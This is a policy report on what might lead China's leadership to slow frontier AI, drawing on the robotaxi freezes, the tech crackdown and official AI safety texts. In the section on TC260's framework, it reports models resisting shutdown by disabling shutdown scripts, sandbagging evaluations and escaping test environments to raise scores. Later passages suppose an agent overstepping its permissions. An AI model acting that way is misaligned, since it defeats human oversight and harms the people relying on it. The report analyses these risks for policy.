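# What could lead China's leadership to restrain frontier AI

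## What restraint would mean and who in Beijing could order it

Companies in China and the United States build most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. The Chinese government has regulated AI products for years, and its leaders say the technology must stay under human control, but they have shown no wish to slow its development. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies petitioned Washington to help "pace" the industry, a term then used for deliberately slowing frontier development. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, looked for similar interest in Beijing and found no sign of it.

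Four kinds of event might change the leaders' minds. An AI incident inside China could threaten social stability, the authorities' term for the absence of unrest, panic and organised discontent. An AI system could cause a loss-of-control scare by acting outside what its operators authorised when they cannot promptly stop it. Washington could credibly offer to hold back if China does the same. Or the two governments could agree on limits that each can check by monitoring the other's computing power.

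### Four levels of restraint

Restraint here means a decision by the leadership that makes frontier AI advance or spread more slowly than it otherwise would. Most Chinese AI regulation doesn't meet that definition. Rules that force chatbots to echo the Party's positions, for example, change a model's output but not the pace of development.

What China would lose through restraint can be estimated only roughly, from the industry's growth and from how far the best Chinese models lag behind the best American ones. China's core AI industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to official figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026), and The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) put expected growth for 2026 at more than 30%. That is about 360 billion yuan of new business in a year, or 30 billion a month, in a category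 that includes much more than frontier models. Chinese researchers put the lag at months or more in a Wall Street Journal report that Mint (2026) carried. The gap looks even smaller by benchmark score. Hajdari cites Stanford University's AI Index, which had the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

The mildest level is a deployment freeze, a halt to new uses of a product or new permits for it. The clearest examples are the halts to new robotaxi permits in 2024 and 2026. A freeze delays expansion by some months for a few firms and their host cities, probably costing well under one per cent of the industry's turnover, while engineers continue training models.

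A release restriction goes further by barring a developer from publishing or selling a finished model, or by requiring approval first. Suppose the authorities required Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, to get a permit before posting the weights of its next model (the parameters that let anyone run and modify it). The lag would hardly change, because Moonshot would still have the model. But China would lose reach, since its developers compete with American firms largely through cheap open models. The order would also have to come before the weights were posted, because no regulator can recall copies that others have already downloaded.

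A training pause is a halt or cap on the training of more capable models, such as a six-month ban on any run above a set amount of compute (chips and processing power, measured in operations, or FLOP). The main harm to China would be a longer lag behind the United States, rather than lost money. If American laboratories carried on, a six-month pause could add up to six months to that lag, which might double it, since China is only months behind. Some of the 30 billion yuan a month would be lost too, though probably not much at first, because companies could keep selling their existing models.

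A mutual limit is a restriction that China and the United States each accept on condition that the other keeps it, such as a shared ceiling on the size of training runs. In principle the two governments could attach the same condition to a freeze or a release rule, so a restriction belongs to this level because of the condition, whatever activity it stops. If the Americans complied, China's lag behind the United States would stay roughly the same, so China would give up much less than it would by pausing alone. But it would have to let foreigners check its data centres and accept the risk that the other side cheats.

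### Who could give the order

Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Communist Party, leads the Politburo and its seven-member Standing Committee, which decides the largest questions of national policy. He brought AI to the Politburo at a group study session in April 2025, where he told members that China should mobilise resources nationwide, rely on its own strength and put applications first, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025).

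Lower-ranking officials repeat such lines almost word for word. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described the country's AI policy with the same three points in a September 2026 article. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, copied a passage from Xi's July 2026 speech into the principles of its latest safety framework, including the list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Officials who follow the leadership's wording this closely seem unlikely to slow frontier AI on their own initiative.

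Four bodies below the Standing Committee hold the working levers.

| Body | Main levers | Restraint within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Security assessment and registration of generative AI services before public launch; summoning firms and ordering corrections | Release restriction; removal of a service |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Telecoms and vehicle permits; industry standards; security alerts about products | Deployment freeze in one sector |
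| Ministry of State Security | Counter-espionage investigations; a seat in national cybersecurity reviews | Action against a particular firm, deal or foreign tool |
| National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body | Approval of large investment projects; state funding; planning of data-centre hubs | A squeeze on compute, and through it on training |

The Cyberspace Administration is the most important of the four for AI models. It doubles as the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs, so it has a shorter path to the top leadership than an ordinary ministry. Its main instrument is review before release. Hajdari writes that Chinese models must clear government safety and content reviews before they come out, but that the rules do not cover changes developers make afterwards. China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, also exempt organisations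 that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a much stronger system without registering it.

The planning commission comes closest to controlling training, because frontier runs need large data centres, which need approvals, land and electricity. Using this influence to hold developers back would work against the commission's own programme of building more compute, so it seems very unlikely to do so without an instruction from the Standing Committee.

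In practice the agencies often act together. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents, programs that use a model and computer tools to carry out long tasks with little human involvement. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk and tells developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. These measures concern how agents behave once they are running and do not cap what a developer may train.

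The ministries could order a deployment freeze on their own authority, and the Cyberspace Administration could probably tighten releases by changing how it handles registrations. A training pause would contradict goals Xi has personally set, so he or the Standing Committee would have to order it. The leaders would also have to approve a mutual limit with Washington, since only they can commit China to such a deal. The summits of September and November 2026 might prepare one.

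### The official position in late 2026

Three texts from the summer and autumn of 2026 set out the positions of the leadership and its agencies. All three combine concern about security with a push for development, often within a few lines. Xi's speech and the safety framework both mention loss of control, while Chen's article is the most explicit about rivalry between the major powers.

The most authoritative statement is Xi's keynote address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, transcribed in *Full text* (Xi, 2026). He made four "observations" on how countries should handle AI. He began with innovation, calling the moment a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source and openness. His second observation was about security. He wanted legal, monitoring and emergency systems strong enough to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and in the next sentence he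 urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which listeners would have connected with American limits on chip exports. Near the end he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

In that last phrase, the one man who could order a training pause expressed the fear of losing control. But the tools he listed are for managing a technology while it moves fast. He compared Chinese policy to a "fine steed" that "gallops with both speed and stability", and he did not suggest slowing down anywhere in the address.

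TC260 has gone into much more technical detail. It has published its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework's recommendations and guidelines lack the force of law, but they show what the regulator's experts take seriously. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read version 2.0 as evidence of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Mint quotes a passage from that version about a future AI that might "autonomously acquire external resources, replicate itself and develop self-awareness" and then compete with humanity for control.

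TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, has a boxed passage on unexpected autonomous behaviour that has already happened, based on industry reports. Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish their task. Some worked out that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse. Others broke out of a test environment and intruded into real external systems to raise their scores. In the preface, the committee adds that AI now shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, in which systems help to make themselves better. Whether the speed and direction of this trend will outrun human foresight and control "demands attention and vigilance", the committee writes, in the English wording reproduced in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from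 China* (2026).

TC260's governing principles make promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and treat risk prevention as the start and end point of governance. The committee wants regulators to tolerate error in supervised trial zones, and it lists foreign export controls among the supply-chain dangers, in the same chapter as models that refuse to shut down. But the principles also call for timely measures against risks to human survival and for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risk. An official who wanted to justify restraint could cite both passages, though neither commits anyone to a pause.

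Chen Yixin's article came out on 13 September, the day before the framework, in a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration runs. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and describes innovation as the primary driving force, with security as the baseline requirement. He sets out six dangers, which China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises. Hostile forces can use AI to spread political rumours cheaply. AI makes cyberattacks easier, and Chen cites recent American models as a sign of that change. Foreign spies can use it to gather data. Countries with a lead can choke off other countries' technology, the law is falling behind, and algorithms are changing warfare. None of the six headings is about an AI system escaping its operators' control.

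His remedies match that diagnosis. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* lists the Party's overall leadership first, followed by closer work between departments and a platform for monitoring AI risks. As part of his answer to the threat, Chen, a security minister, also asks for more research into computing chips and core software, and for faster construction of national data and computing networks.

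Observers disagree about how much hope this record justifies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of extinction from AI, presents it as showing a consistent willingness to coordinate. A warning from Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Standing Committee, supports this view. He said at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition" between countries would end in a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, takes the opposite view of Chen's article. *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports him as saying that China's approach to AI safety is adversarial rather than humanitarian. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) noted that Chen did not mention American laboratories' calls to slow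 down.

Both readings have some support, partly because they rest on different sources. Gao's description fits the security minister well but the standards committee, TC260, poorly, since TC260 writes at length about models that misbehave with no enemy involved. MIRI's list shows that Chinese leaders will talk about loss of control and want international rules on it, but not that they would accept a slower pace, and its extracts from Xi's speech leave out the passages on growth. The Cyberspace Administration has the most control over releases. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) reported that its chief engineer, Wu Dong, said in November 2025 that China would continue to prioritise AI development through the five-year plan for 2026–30.

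Like the officials, Chinese AI companies are pursuing safety alongside speed. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.AI, told staff in July 2026 that the firm would spend two years on systems that can improve themselves, according to Mint. He also promised billions of dollars for what he called "extreme safety governance", including work on how models reach their decisions.

### Four questions to put to each case

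Statements like these can support almost any forecast, so what Beijing has done after past shocks and offers is a better guide. Four questions, written for this report rather than taken from the literature, make the cases comparable.

1. Did the leaders learn of the event? Local officials and companies have reasons to hide bad news, and censors can remove a story before it spreads. The best evidence is a remark by Xi or another Standing Committee member, or an order from a central ministry. Heavy coverage in state media is weaker evidence but still counts. Where the trigger is an American offer, the equivalent is whether it reached someone with the power to accept it.

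2. Did they blame the technology, or a firm or a foreign rival? A great deal hangs on this. If the fault lies with a company, the natural response is to punish the company and let its competitors carry on. If it lies with the United States, the natural response is to speed up, and Chen's article shows how readily a security official gets there. Only a judgement that the technology itself is unsafe points towards slowing all developers at once.

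3. Was there a measure whose cost they would bear? Alarm with no affordable instrument tends to end in speeches and new standards. A permit freeze is cheap and a ministry can order it within days, whereas a training pause has no ready-made legal tool and would widen the lag. The cost also depends on timing, since a step that looks ruinous while American laboratories race ahead may look tolerable once they have stopped.

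4. Did the restraint outlast the shock? Regulators everywhere halt things for a few weeks after an accident. For frontier AI the more telling sign is whether the restriction still held after the news had faded and the firm at fault had fixed the immediate defect. Some cases from 2026 are too recent for an answer.

A "no" to any of the first three questions usually settles a case, because the leaders then lacked the knowledge, a reason or an acceptable means to act. If the restraint was only a deployment freeze, four answers of "yes" would show that Beijing can hold back a product, but not that it would stop training a model.

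## The robotaxi permit freezes of 2024 and 2026

China has twice stopped issuing permits for driverless taxis, both times after trouble that began in Wuhan with cars run by Baidu, the search and AI company behind Apollo Go, the country's largest robotaxi service. Robotaxis aren't frontier AI, since their software does little besides drive a car, but the freezes are the closest China has come to the first of the four triggers. In both cases, an AI product that Beijing was promoting caused trouble at home, and Beijing responded by freezing deployment.

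| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Dispute over Apollo Go and drivers' jobs in Wuhan | Press reports, a taxi company's statement |
| Second half of 2024 | Cities slow and then halt approvals | Press reports; no published order |
| 30–31 December 2024 | Wuhan and Beijing announce new self-driving regulations | Official |
| Early 2025 | Permits resume | Press reports |
| 31 March 2026 | More than 100 Apollo Go cars stall in Wuhan | Police statement; the number comes from a traffic officer and Chinese media |
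| 1 April | Apollo Go stops taking orders across Wuhan | Baidu's customer service |
| 14 April | Three ministries order safety checks in every pilot city | Official |
| 29 April | News of a halt to new permits | Unnamed sources |
| Late June | Industry-wide safety review ends | Unnamed sources |
| By 23 July | Permits resume in some cities | Unnamed sources; one company's announcement |
| 3 August | Apollo Go takes bookings in three Wuhan districts | Press reports |

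No ministry seems to have published a start or end date for either freeze, so their lengths are estimates. The 2024 freeze lasted roughly three to six months. The 2026 freeze lasted about three months, and at most 113 days if it began in April. Baidu's service in Wuhan was closed for about four months.

### Drivers' jobs and the first freeze

Apollo Go began offering driverless rides across most of Wuhan in June 2024, at prices that human drivers could not match. Bloomberg's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes as Baidu’s robotaxi fleet hits* (2024) describes a half-hour test ride that cost 14 yuan after a discount of almost 26 yuan, about a third of the fare in a comparable premium taxi. A local taxi company signed a statement calling for limits on where the cars could operate. In July an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian, and footage of the collision set off a much wider online argument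 about the threat to drivers' livelihoods, according to the news site Sixth Tone.

Reuters' *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace* reported that China had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers, up from 4.4 million two years earlier. Driving had become a last resort for people who had lost work elsewhere, and economists told Reuters that this might lead the government to "tap the brakes" on robotaxis. Robotaxis had taken very little of the drivers' work by then. Zhai (2025), in *Can Driverless Taxis Ensure Safety and Punctuality?*, put the Wuhan fleet at around 400 cars and its share of the local market at 1%. Officials were therefore reacting to the possibility of unrest over job losses that had mostly not happened yet.

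Later accounts make the 2024 unrest sound more dramatic than reports from the time. In 2026 Bloomberg wrote that Wuhan residents had "protested" and that regulators froze approvals "to calm public sentiment". The coverage from July and August 2024 describes angry posts, the taxi company's appeal and complaints about traffic jams, but no street demonstrations. Beijing made no public statement, according to MLex's *China's robotaxi ambitions prompt soul searching on job losses in Wuhan* (2024).

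The sources also disagree on when the freeze began. Bloomberg dates it to late 2024 and says permits returned in early 2025. Zhai, a reporter for the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes a "policy cooling-off period" of nearly six months that was ending by late December, when the carmaker SAIC's subsidiary IM Motors announced a licence to test highly automated cars. Perhaps officials began delaying applications in the summer and stopped approving any in the autumn. Some places were still loosening their rules in the summer. Hengqin, an island in the south, allowed self-driving tests on all its public roads around the end of July.

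The freeze set the companies back some months, but it ended with new laws that favoured the industry and gave it a firmer legal footing. Wuhan announced its regulations on 30 December and Beijing passed its own the next day. Caixin's *China Clears More Obstacles for Robotaxis* (2025) describes Wuhan's as rules to support the development of "intelligent connected vehicles", the official term that covers self-driving cars.

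### The Wuhan outage and the second freeze

Officials were actively promoting automated driving again by January 2026, when Shanghai published a plan for highly automated taxis, buses and trucks. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海高级别自动驾驶引领区“模速智行”行动计划* (2026) set a target of more than 6 million passenger trips by 2027.

On the evening of 31 March, Apollo Go cars stopped across Wuhan, some on elevated roads. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reported that passengers were stuck for hours and that videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stalled cars. The police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure, police say*.

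The central government responded two weeks later, through fairly junior offices. Internet Info Agency (2026) names them as a department of the industry ministry, the traffic bureau of the public security ministry, and the transport ministry's transport services department. At a meeting on 14 April, they told local authorities to examine their road tests in light of recent safety incidents and correct any problems.

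Bloomberg reported the halt to new permits on 29 April, in an article The Straits Times ran as *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The halt applied to "level four" vehicles, which can drive without human intervention. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand into another city. Baidu's Wuhan service remained closed while local authorities investigated.

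Robotaxis already on the road elsewhere could keep operating. Pony AI, a rival operator, said its services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen were running normally and that it was still preparing to open in Changsha and Hangzhou. WeRide, another rival, also reported normal service. Apart from stopping new road tests, the reported measures did not restrict research, so engineers could keep improving the driving software and testing it under existing permits. Officials also kept writing rules for the industry's next steps. On 6 May, a week after news of the freeze broke, Chongqing issued rules for testing self-driving cars on its motorways (重庆市经济和信息化委员会, *重庆市智能网联汽车高速公路测试管理细则（试行）*, 2026).

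Bloomberg's anonymous sources supplied almost everything known about the freeze itself, including its scope, the end of the safety review in late June and the gradual return of permits. Reuters said in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* that it could not immediately verify the story, and the three ministries did not answer its questions. The account is still probably right. Neither Pony AI nor WeRide denied it in their statements that day, and the self-driving company Momenta announced a new licence in July, just as Bloomberg's sources said permits were coming back.

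### What companies had to do before permits resumed

No list of conditions has come to light. The closest thing to one is the safety review. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg report, says permits returned city by city after the review was complete. Momenta's licence was for trials in Shenzhen, where the local government had just lowered the barriers to entry and was considering whether to open the whole city to robotaxis.

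Baidu seems to have faced tighter limits in Wuhan. In early July, residents began posting videos of its cars, some of which had safety drivers inside. By 3 August, passengers could book rides in three districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The service stayed in the suburbs, away from the busiest streets. 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had fixed, although the city's transport bureau had promised in April to publish the findings.

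The binding safety standards that might look like a further condition can't have originated with the outage, though the scare may have sped them up. 陈 (2026), in *工信部：全国累计发放智能网联汽车测试示范牌照超2万张*, reported that an industry ministry official, Guo Shougang, said on 27 July that the ministry had recently issued mandatory national standards for automated driving. The public consultation on the drafts had closed on 13 April, the day before the ministries' meeting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on safety requirements* (2026), so the ministry must have started work on them before the outage.

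### The case against the four questions

Central officials learned of the 2026 outage, because three ministries issued orders about it. Neither Xi nor any other member of the Standing Committee has commented on it publicly, and the rank of the offices involved suggests the matter didn't need to reach them. The evidence for 2024 is weaker, since it consists mainly of the freeze itself.

The record is mixed on where the blame lay. The permit halt in 2026 covered every company, which suggests that officials doubted the technology, or at least how the whole industry was managing it. Yet only Baidu had to take existing cars off the road. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, said a preliminary inquiry had traced the outage to Baidu engineers who ordered the cars to stop to collect data. If so, Baidu's bad management was at fault. This is uncertain, because the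 report is second-hand and Bloomberg wrote in July that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause. In 2024 the main complaint was that the cars were cheap and plentiful enough to threaten drivers' incomes, so making them safer would not have resolved it.

The leaders could easily bear the cost. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9% on the day of the news, and its two main rivals' shares fell by around 2%, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The direct loss in Wuhan was also small. Baidu lost about a million rides if about 400 cars stood idle for four months and each would have made 20 trips a day, the peak average that 金融科技日报 gives. At 40 yuan each, the undiscounted price of Bloomberg's test ride, those rides would have brought in about 40 million yuan. Delayed expansion cost the industry more, but the whole sector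 is small. Soochow Securities expects it to be worth 83.1 billion yuan by 2030, about 7% of what China's core AI industry was worth in 2025.

Neither freeze lasted long after the shock that prompted it. *工信部：稳妥推进智能网联汽车生产准入和上路通行试点* (崔, 2026) reports that nine government departments issued a plan in September 2026 for large-scale use of self-driving cars by 2030. It also reports promises of stronger safety supervision. On 21 October, less than seven months after the cars stalled, Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of industry, pledged to speed up large-scale trials, according to 快科技's *燃油出租车要慌了！多地新型无人车开始投放* (2026).

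### Why the freeze was cheap, and whether a frontier model would be different

Officials already had the power to stop robotaxi fleets from growing. National rules from 2021 leave permits to cities. Under Xiamen's draft testing rules for 2026, for example, the industry, transport and police authorities run a joint system, and the traffic police issue temporary plates for test vehicles. A city can halt a fleet's growth by issuing no more plates, without passing a new law or announcing the decision.

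The Cyberspace Administration can similarly restrict AI services through registration, but a permit controls software much less tightly than it controls a fleet of cars. Baidu needs permission for each extra batch of taxis, whereas a chatbot that has passed review can add millions of users without another permit. The most popular models could therefore keep spreading even if the agency halted new registrations. The robotaxi precedent doesn't apply to training, which needs no registration.

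The outage was also highly visible. Stalled cars blocked main roads in Wuhan, passengers filmed them, and the police had to explain the situation within hours, although the public was still waiting months later to learn why the cars had stopped. Some failures of a frontier model would be just as visible, for example if a popular AI agent began deleting its users' files. Others could happen entirely inside a company. If a model deliberately did badly on a safety test, its developer might be the only one able to notice and would have good reason to keep quiet, so officials might never learn that there was anything to investigate.

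The biggest difference from frontier AI is the race with the United States. Few people in China seem to have feared that a few months' wait for more robotaxis would let American companies pull ahead. Tang Yao, an economist at Peking University, told Reuters in 2024 that China did not need to go at the fastest speed because "we are already at the forefront". But Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, told Bloomberg the same summer that Chinese companies were by no means leading. Even so, the halt applied to every company that might have taken Baidu's place on Chinese streets, so no rival could use it to win the home market. Chinese firms could also still compete abroad. Baidu began road tests in Switzerland and London while its Wuhan service was closed or only just returning.

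Beijing also froze permits while American services were expanding. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) noted that six more American cities were due to get robotaxis that year. Rivalry may still have helped end the freeze, since Bloomberg took the return of permits as a sign that the government was again prioritizing advanced technology in its competition with the United States.

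A training pause would put that pressure on the leaders from the first day, because China would fall further behind for as long as American laboratories kept training. The leaders would have much less to fear from stopping new permits for a consumer product, such as a companion chatbot, because its developer could keep working on the underlying model.

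## The technology crackdown of 2020–2022 and a frontier-model incident at home

Beijing has sometimes accepted far greater losses for the sake of control than a permit freeze would cause. From November 2020, it spent more than two years disciplining China's largest internet companies, while investors lost over a trillion dollars. The campaign is the best evidence that the leadership can crack down on an industry it had promoted, so it offers some guidance on what might follow if a frontier model caused serious harm in China.

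### How the crackdown began and what it cost

For most of the 2010s, regulators rarely interfered with companies such as the online retailer Alibaba and the WeChat owner Tencent. The government had made the digital economy a priority, and no agency wanted to appear to obstruct the leadership. In an April 2024 interview with The Wire China, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who wrote a book on the crackdown, explained what changed, starting with financial risk.

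After two private financial groups, Anbang and Tomorrow, collapsed in scandal, the central bank worried that it might have to rescue Ant Group, the payments and lending company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ant could borrow from state banks and lend to consumers while risking little of its own money. The central bank had been tightening its rules since 2018, but Ant went ahead with a share sale that valued it at about $320 billion, more than J.P. Morgan. In November 2020 the authorities stopped the sale at the last minute.

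Other agencies then joined in. Zhang says that once the leadership had signalled a campaign, agencies tended to go too far because they wanted to show loyalty and expand their own powers. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. The Cyberspace Administration investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after its New York listing and ordered app stores to remove its app. The government also wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry.

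These orders stopped a share sale, a foreign listing and some entire lines of business, but not research. Chinese companies led the world market for facial recognition throughout the period. The campaign targeted finance, data and market power, so even the harshest intervention in the sector's history did not restrain AI development in the sense used here.

The cost was still very large. A July 2023 Reuters report carried by ThePrint said Alibaba, Tencent and other companies had lost roughly $1.1 trillion in market value. Alibaba and Tencent had their first quarterly revenue drops in 2022 and cut thousands of jobs, according to Magzter's *China's Tech Truce*, though the pandemic was also to blame. Some of the damage lasted, and in 2024 BNN Bloomberg's *Why China Tech Isn't Rebounding After Government Crackdown Ended* reported that Alibaba had lost more than $600 billion in value since the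 crackdown began. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang says the campaign had few if any benefits, since it scared off capital and seems to have entrenched the largest companies.

Officials began signalling a gentler approach during 2022, as China Briefing's *China Eases its Crackdown on the Technology Sector* described. The economy grew only 3.1% that year, and property developers were defaulting. In October Washington restricted exports of advanced chips. In November the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and protests broke out against the government's pandemic lockdowns. The crackdown formally ended in July 2023, 32 months after the halted share sale, when the authorities fined Ant $984 million. *Ant Group gets 'very manageable' $984 million fine* (Chen and Liu, 2023) interpreted the fine as a sign that the crackdown was over.

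### Does Beijing tighten when it feels strong?

The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, places these events in four eras of Chinese AI policy. Its researchers argued in 2025 that Beijing reasserts control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels vulnerable. Strong economic growth, they said, also leads to tighter control, and weak growth to looser control. The latest era began with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model came close to the best American ones in early 2025.

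| Era in Carnegie's account | Economic growth | View of Chinese AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | About 6.5% a year | Catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Largely level with the United States | Company crackdown; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Softer rules, more help for industry |
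| Since early 2025 | Fragile | Strong again, after DeepSeek | Some new controls, with a push for adoption |

The theory better explains how far the crackdown went than why it began. The rebound of 2021 made the economy seem able to withstand a long campaign. But the authorities stopped Ant's share sale in 2020, when growth was the lowest in the table, and the central bank had been pursuing the company since the years that Carnegie describes as permissive. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the rules on recommendation algorithms to another dispute from those years, a 2017 Party backlash against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

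It is also hard to separate the effect of the weak economy from that of the fear of falling behind. Officials were already easing off before ChatGPT came out, so the economy probably mattered first and the fear added to the pressure later. The evidence for the whole pattern also covers little more than one full cycle.

*Agility Over Stability* (Zhang 2022) gives a different explanation. In its model, power is concentrated in a few leaders who are chronically short of information, and the public must "yelp to be heard". Problems therefore build up while agencies do too little. When the leaders finally react, the agencies overshoot.

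Carnegie's account would suggest a mild response to an AI incident during an economic slump, whereas Zhang's would suggest a sharp one if the outcry reached the top leadership. The first robotaxi freeze fits Zhang's account better because it came in 2024, when, according to Carnegie, Beijing was loosening controls. But a permit freeze does little economic damage. Perhaps Beijing will impose small restrictions at any point in the cycle and more damaging ones only when it feels secure.

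Carnegie's researchers leave open what comes next, because confidence in Chinese AI and the state of the economy now point in opposite directions. They report tighter control over DeepSeek. Provincial officials reportedly screened its investors, and some employees had to surrender their passports. These measures protect a national asset without slowing it down, so a return to control would not necessarily mean restraint on frontier AI. Beijing also may not feel very strong. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese developers have limited computing power and are trying to move faster to narrow the gap with American models.

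### What happened to the AI rules

The generative AI rules of 2023 are the clearest case of Beijing backing down. In April the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that would have required developers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, which no company that trains a chatbot on billions of web pages could do. Chinese scholars held roundtables and proposed changes, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly.

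The final text, published in July, called for developers to take effective measures to improve their data, a standard they could meet. The planning commission signed it second, ahead of five other bodies, and Carnegie's researchers read this as a sign that economic policymakers had gained influence over AI. Zhang told The Wire China that the authorities had approved 11 companies within two weeks of the rules taking effect. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) argues that the measures give the public little protection and serve mainly to enable the industry.

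Beijing has since added rules for particular harms. In April 2026, five agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration issued measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. The measures took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins summarises the main duties in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and must remind users how long they have been chatting after every two hours of continuous use. They must also file a safety assessment before launch and again when a service reaches one million registered users.

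These rules also became narrower between the draft and the final text. The December 2025 draft applied to products that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The final text applies only where that interaction is ongoing, and it excludes customer service, work assistants and education. Regulators can suspend new registrations or close a service, so they already have a way to freeze deployment. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). The rules set standards for training data but do not limit a model's size or capability.

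The limits on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can take control of a user's computer to carry out tasks, came much faster. The software became a craze in China in early 2026, and on 10 March the country's computer emergency response agency warned that attackers could easily gain full control of a badly configured system (Liao and Chen, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, 2026). The next day, Bloomberg reported that government agencies, state companies and the largest banks had received notices against installing it on office computers. Some notices banned it, while others required prior approval (The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026).

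Those notices are less certain than the public alert, because Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources and Reuters could not immediately verify its report (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). But they are consistent with officials' public statements at the time. The national internet finance association also warned consumers and financial institutions against the software, according to Caixin's *China Internet Finance Body Raises Alarm Over OpenClaw AI* (2026).

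The state had restricted OpenClaw in its own offices, where a leak would hurt the state most, but ordinary users and private companies could still use it. A photograph in Caixin's article shows people queuing at Baidu's Beijing headquarters on 11 March to have OpenClaw installed. Shenzhen, Wuxi and other cities were subsidising start-ups that built on it.

### If an agent halted payments or hospitals

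Suppose a payments company in a city of ten million people uses an AI agent, running on a Chinese frontier model, to maintain its servers. The agent misreads an instruction and revokes the wrong permissions. For a day, shops cannot take mobile payments and hospitals cannot register patients, until engineers disconnect the agent and restore the system by hand.

Chinese officials have already warned industrial companies about a similar incident. In the warning, published by Huanqiu, they said OpenClaw could exceed its authority, ignore an operator's legitimate instructions and issue faulty commands that stop production lines or even cause accidents.

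The most likely response is a nationwide freeze on deploying agents in payments, hospitals and other essential services. The city and the company would switch off the agent within hours. The Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry would probably issue nationwide orders within days or weeks, along with the central bank for payments and the health authorities for hospitals. Judging by the robotaxi freezes, new installations might stop for three to six months. The central bank could keep the freeze on payment agents in place longer, since it was still working to fix Ant's problems more than two years after it stopped the company's share sale.

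If investigators traced the fault to the model, the government could restrict releases. The Cyberspace Administration could delay registration of new agent products or require extra tests. But if the model's weights were already public, a restriction would mostly affect the next version.

Training would probably continue. The agent did damage because the company had given it too much access, and restricting access would be a more direct remedy than stopping training. The industry ministry's vulnerability platform has already recommended that companies keep OpenClaw away from production systems, deny it administrator rights and have a person approve important operations. Officials could also punish the company, as they punished Ant, Alibaba and Didi, and its competitors could go on building models.

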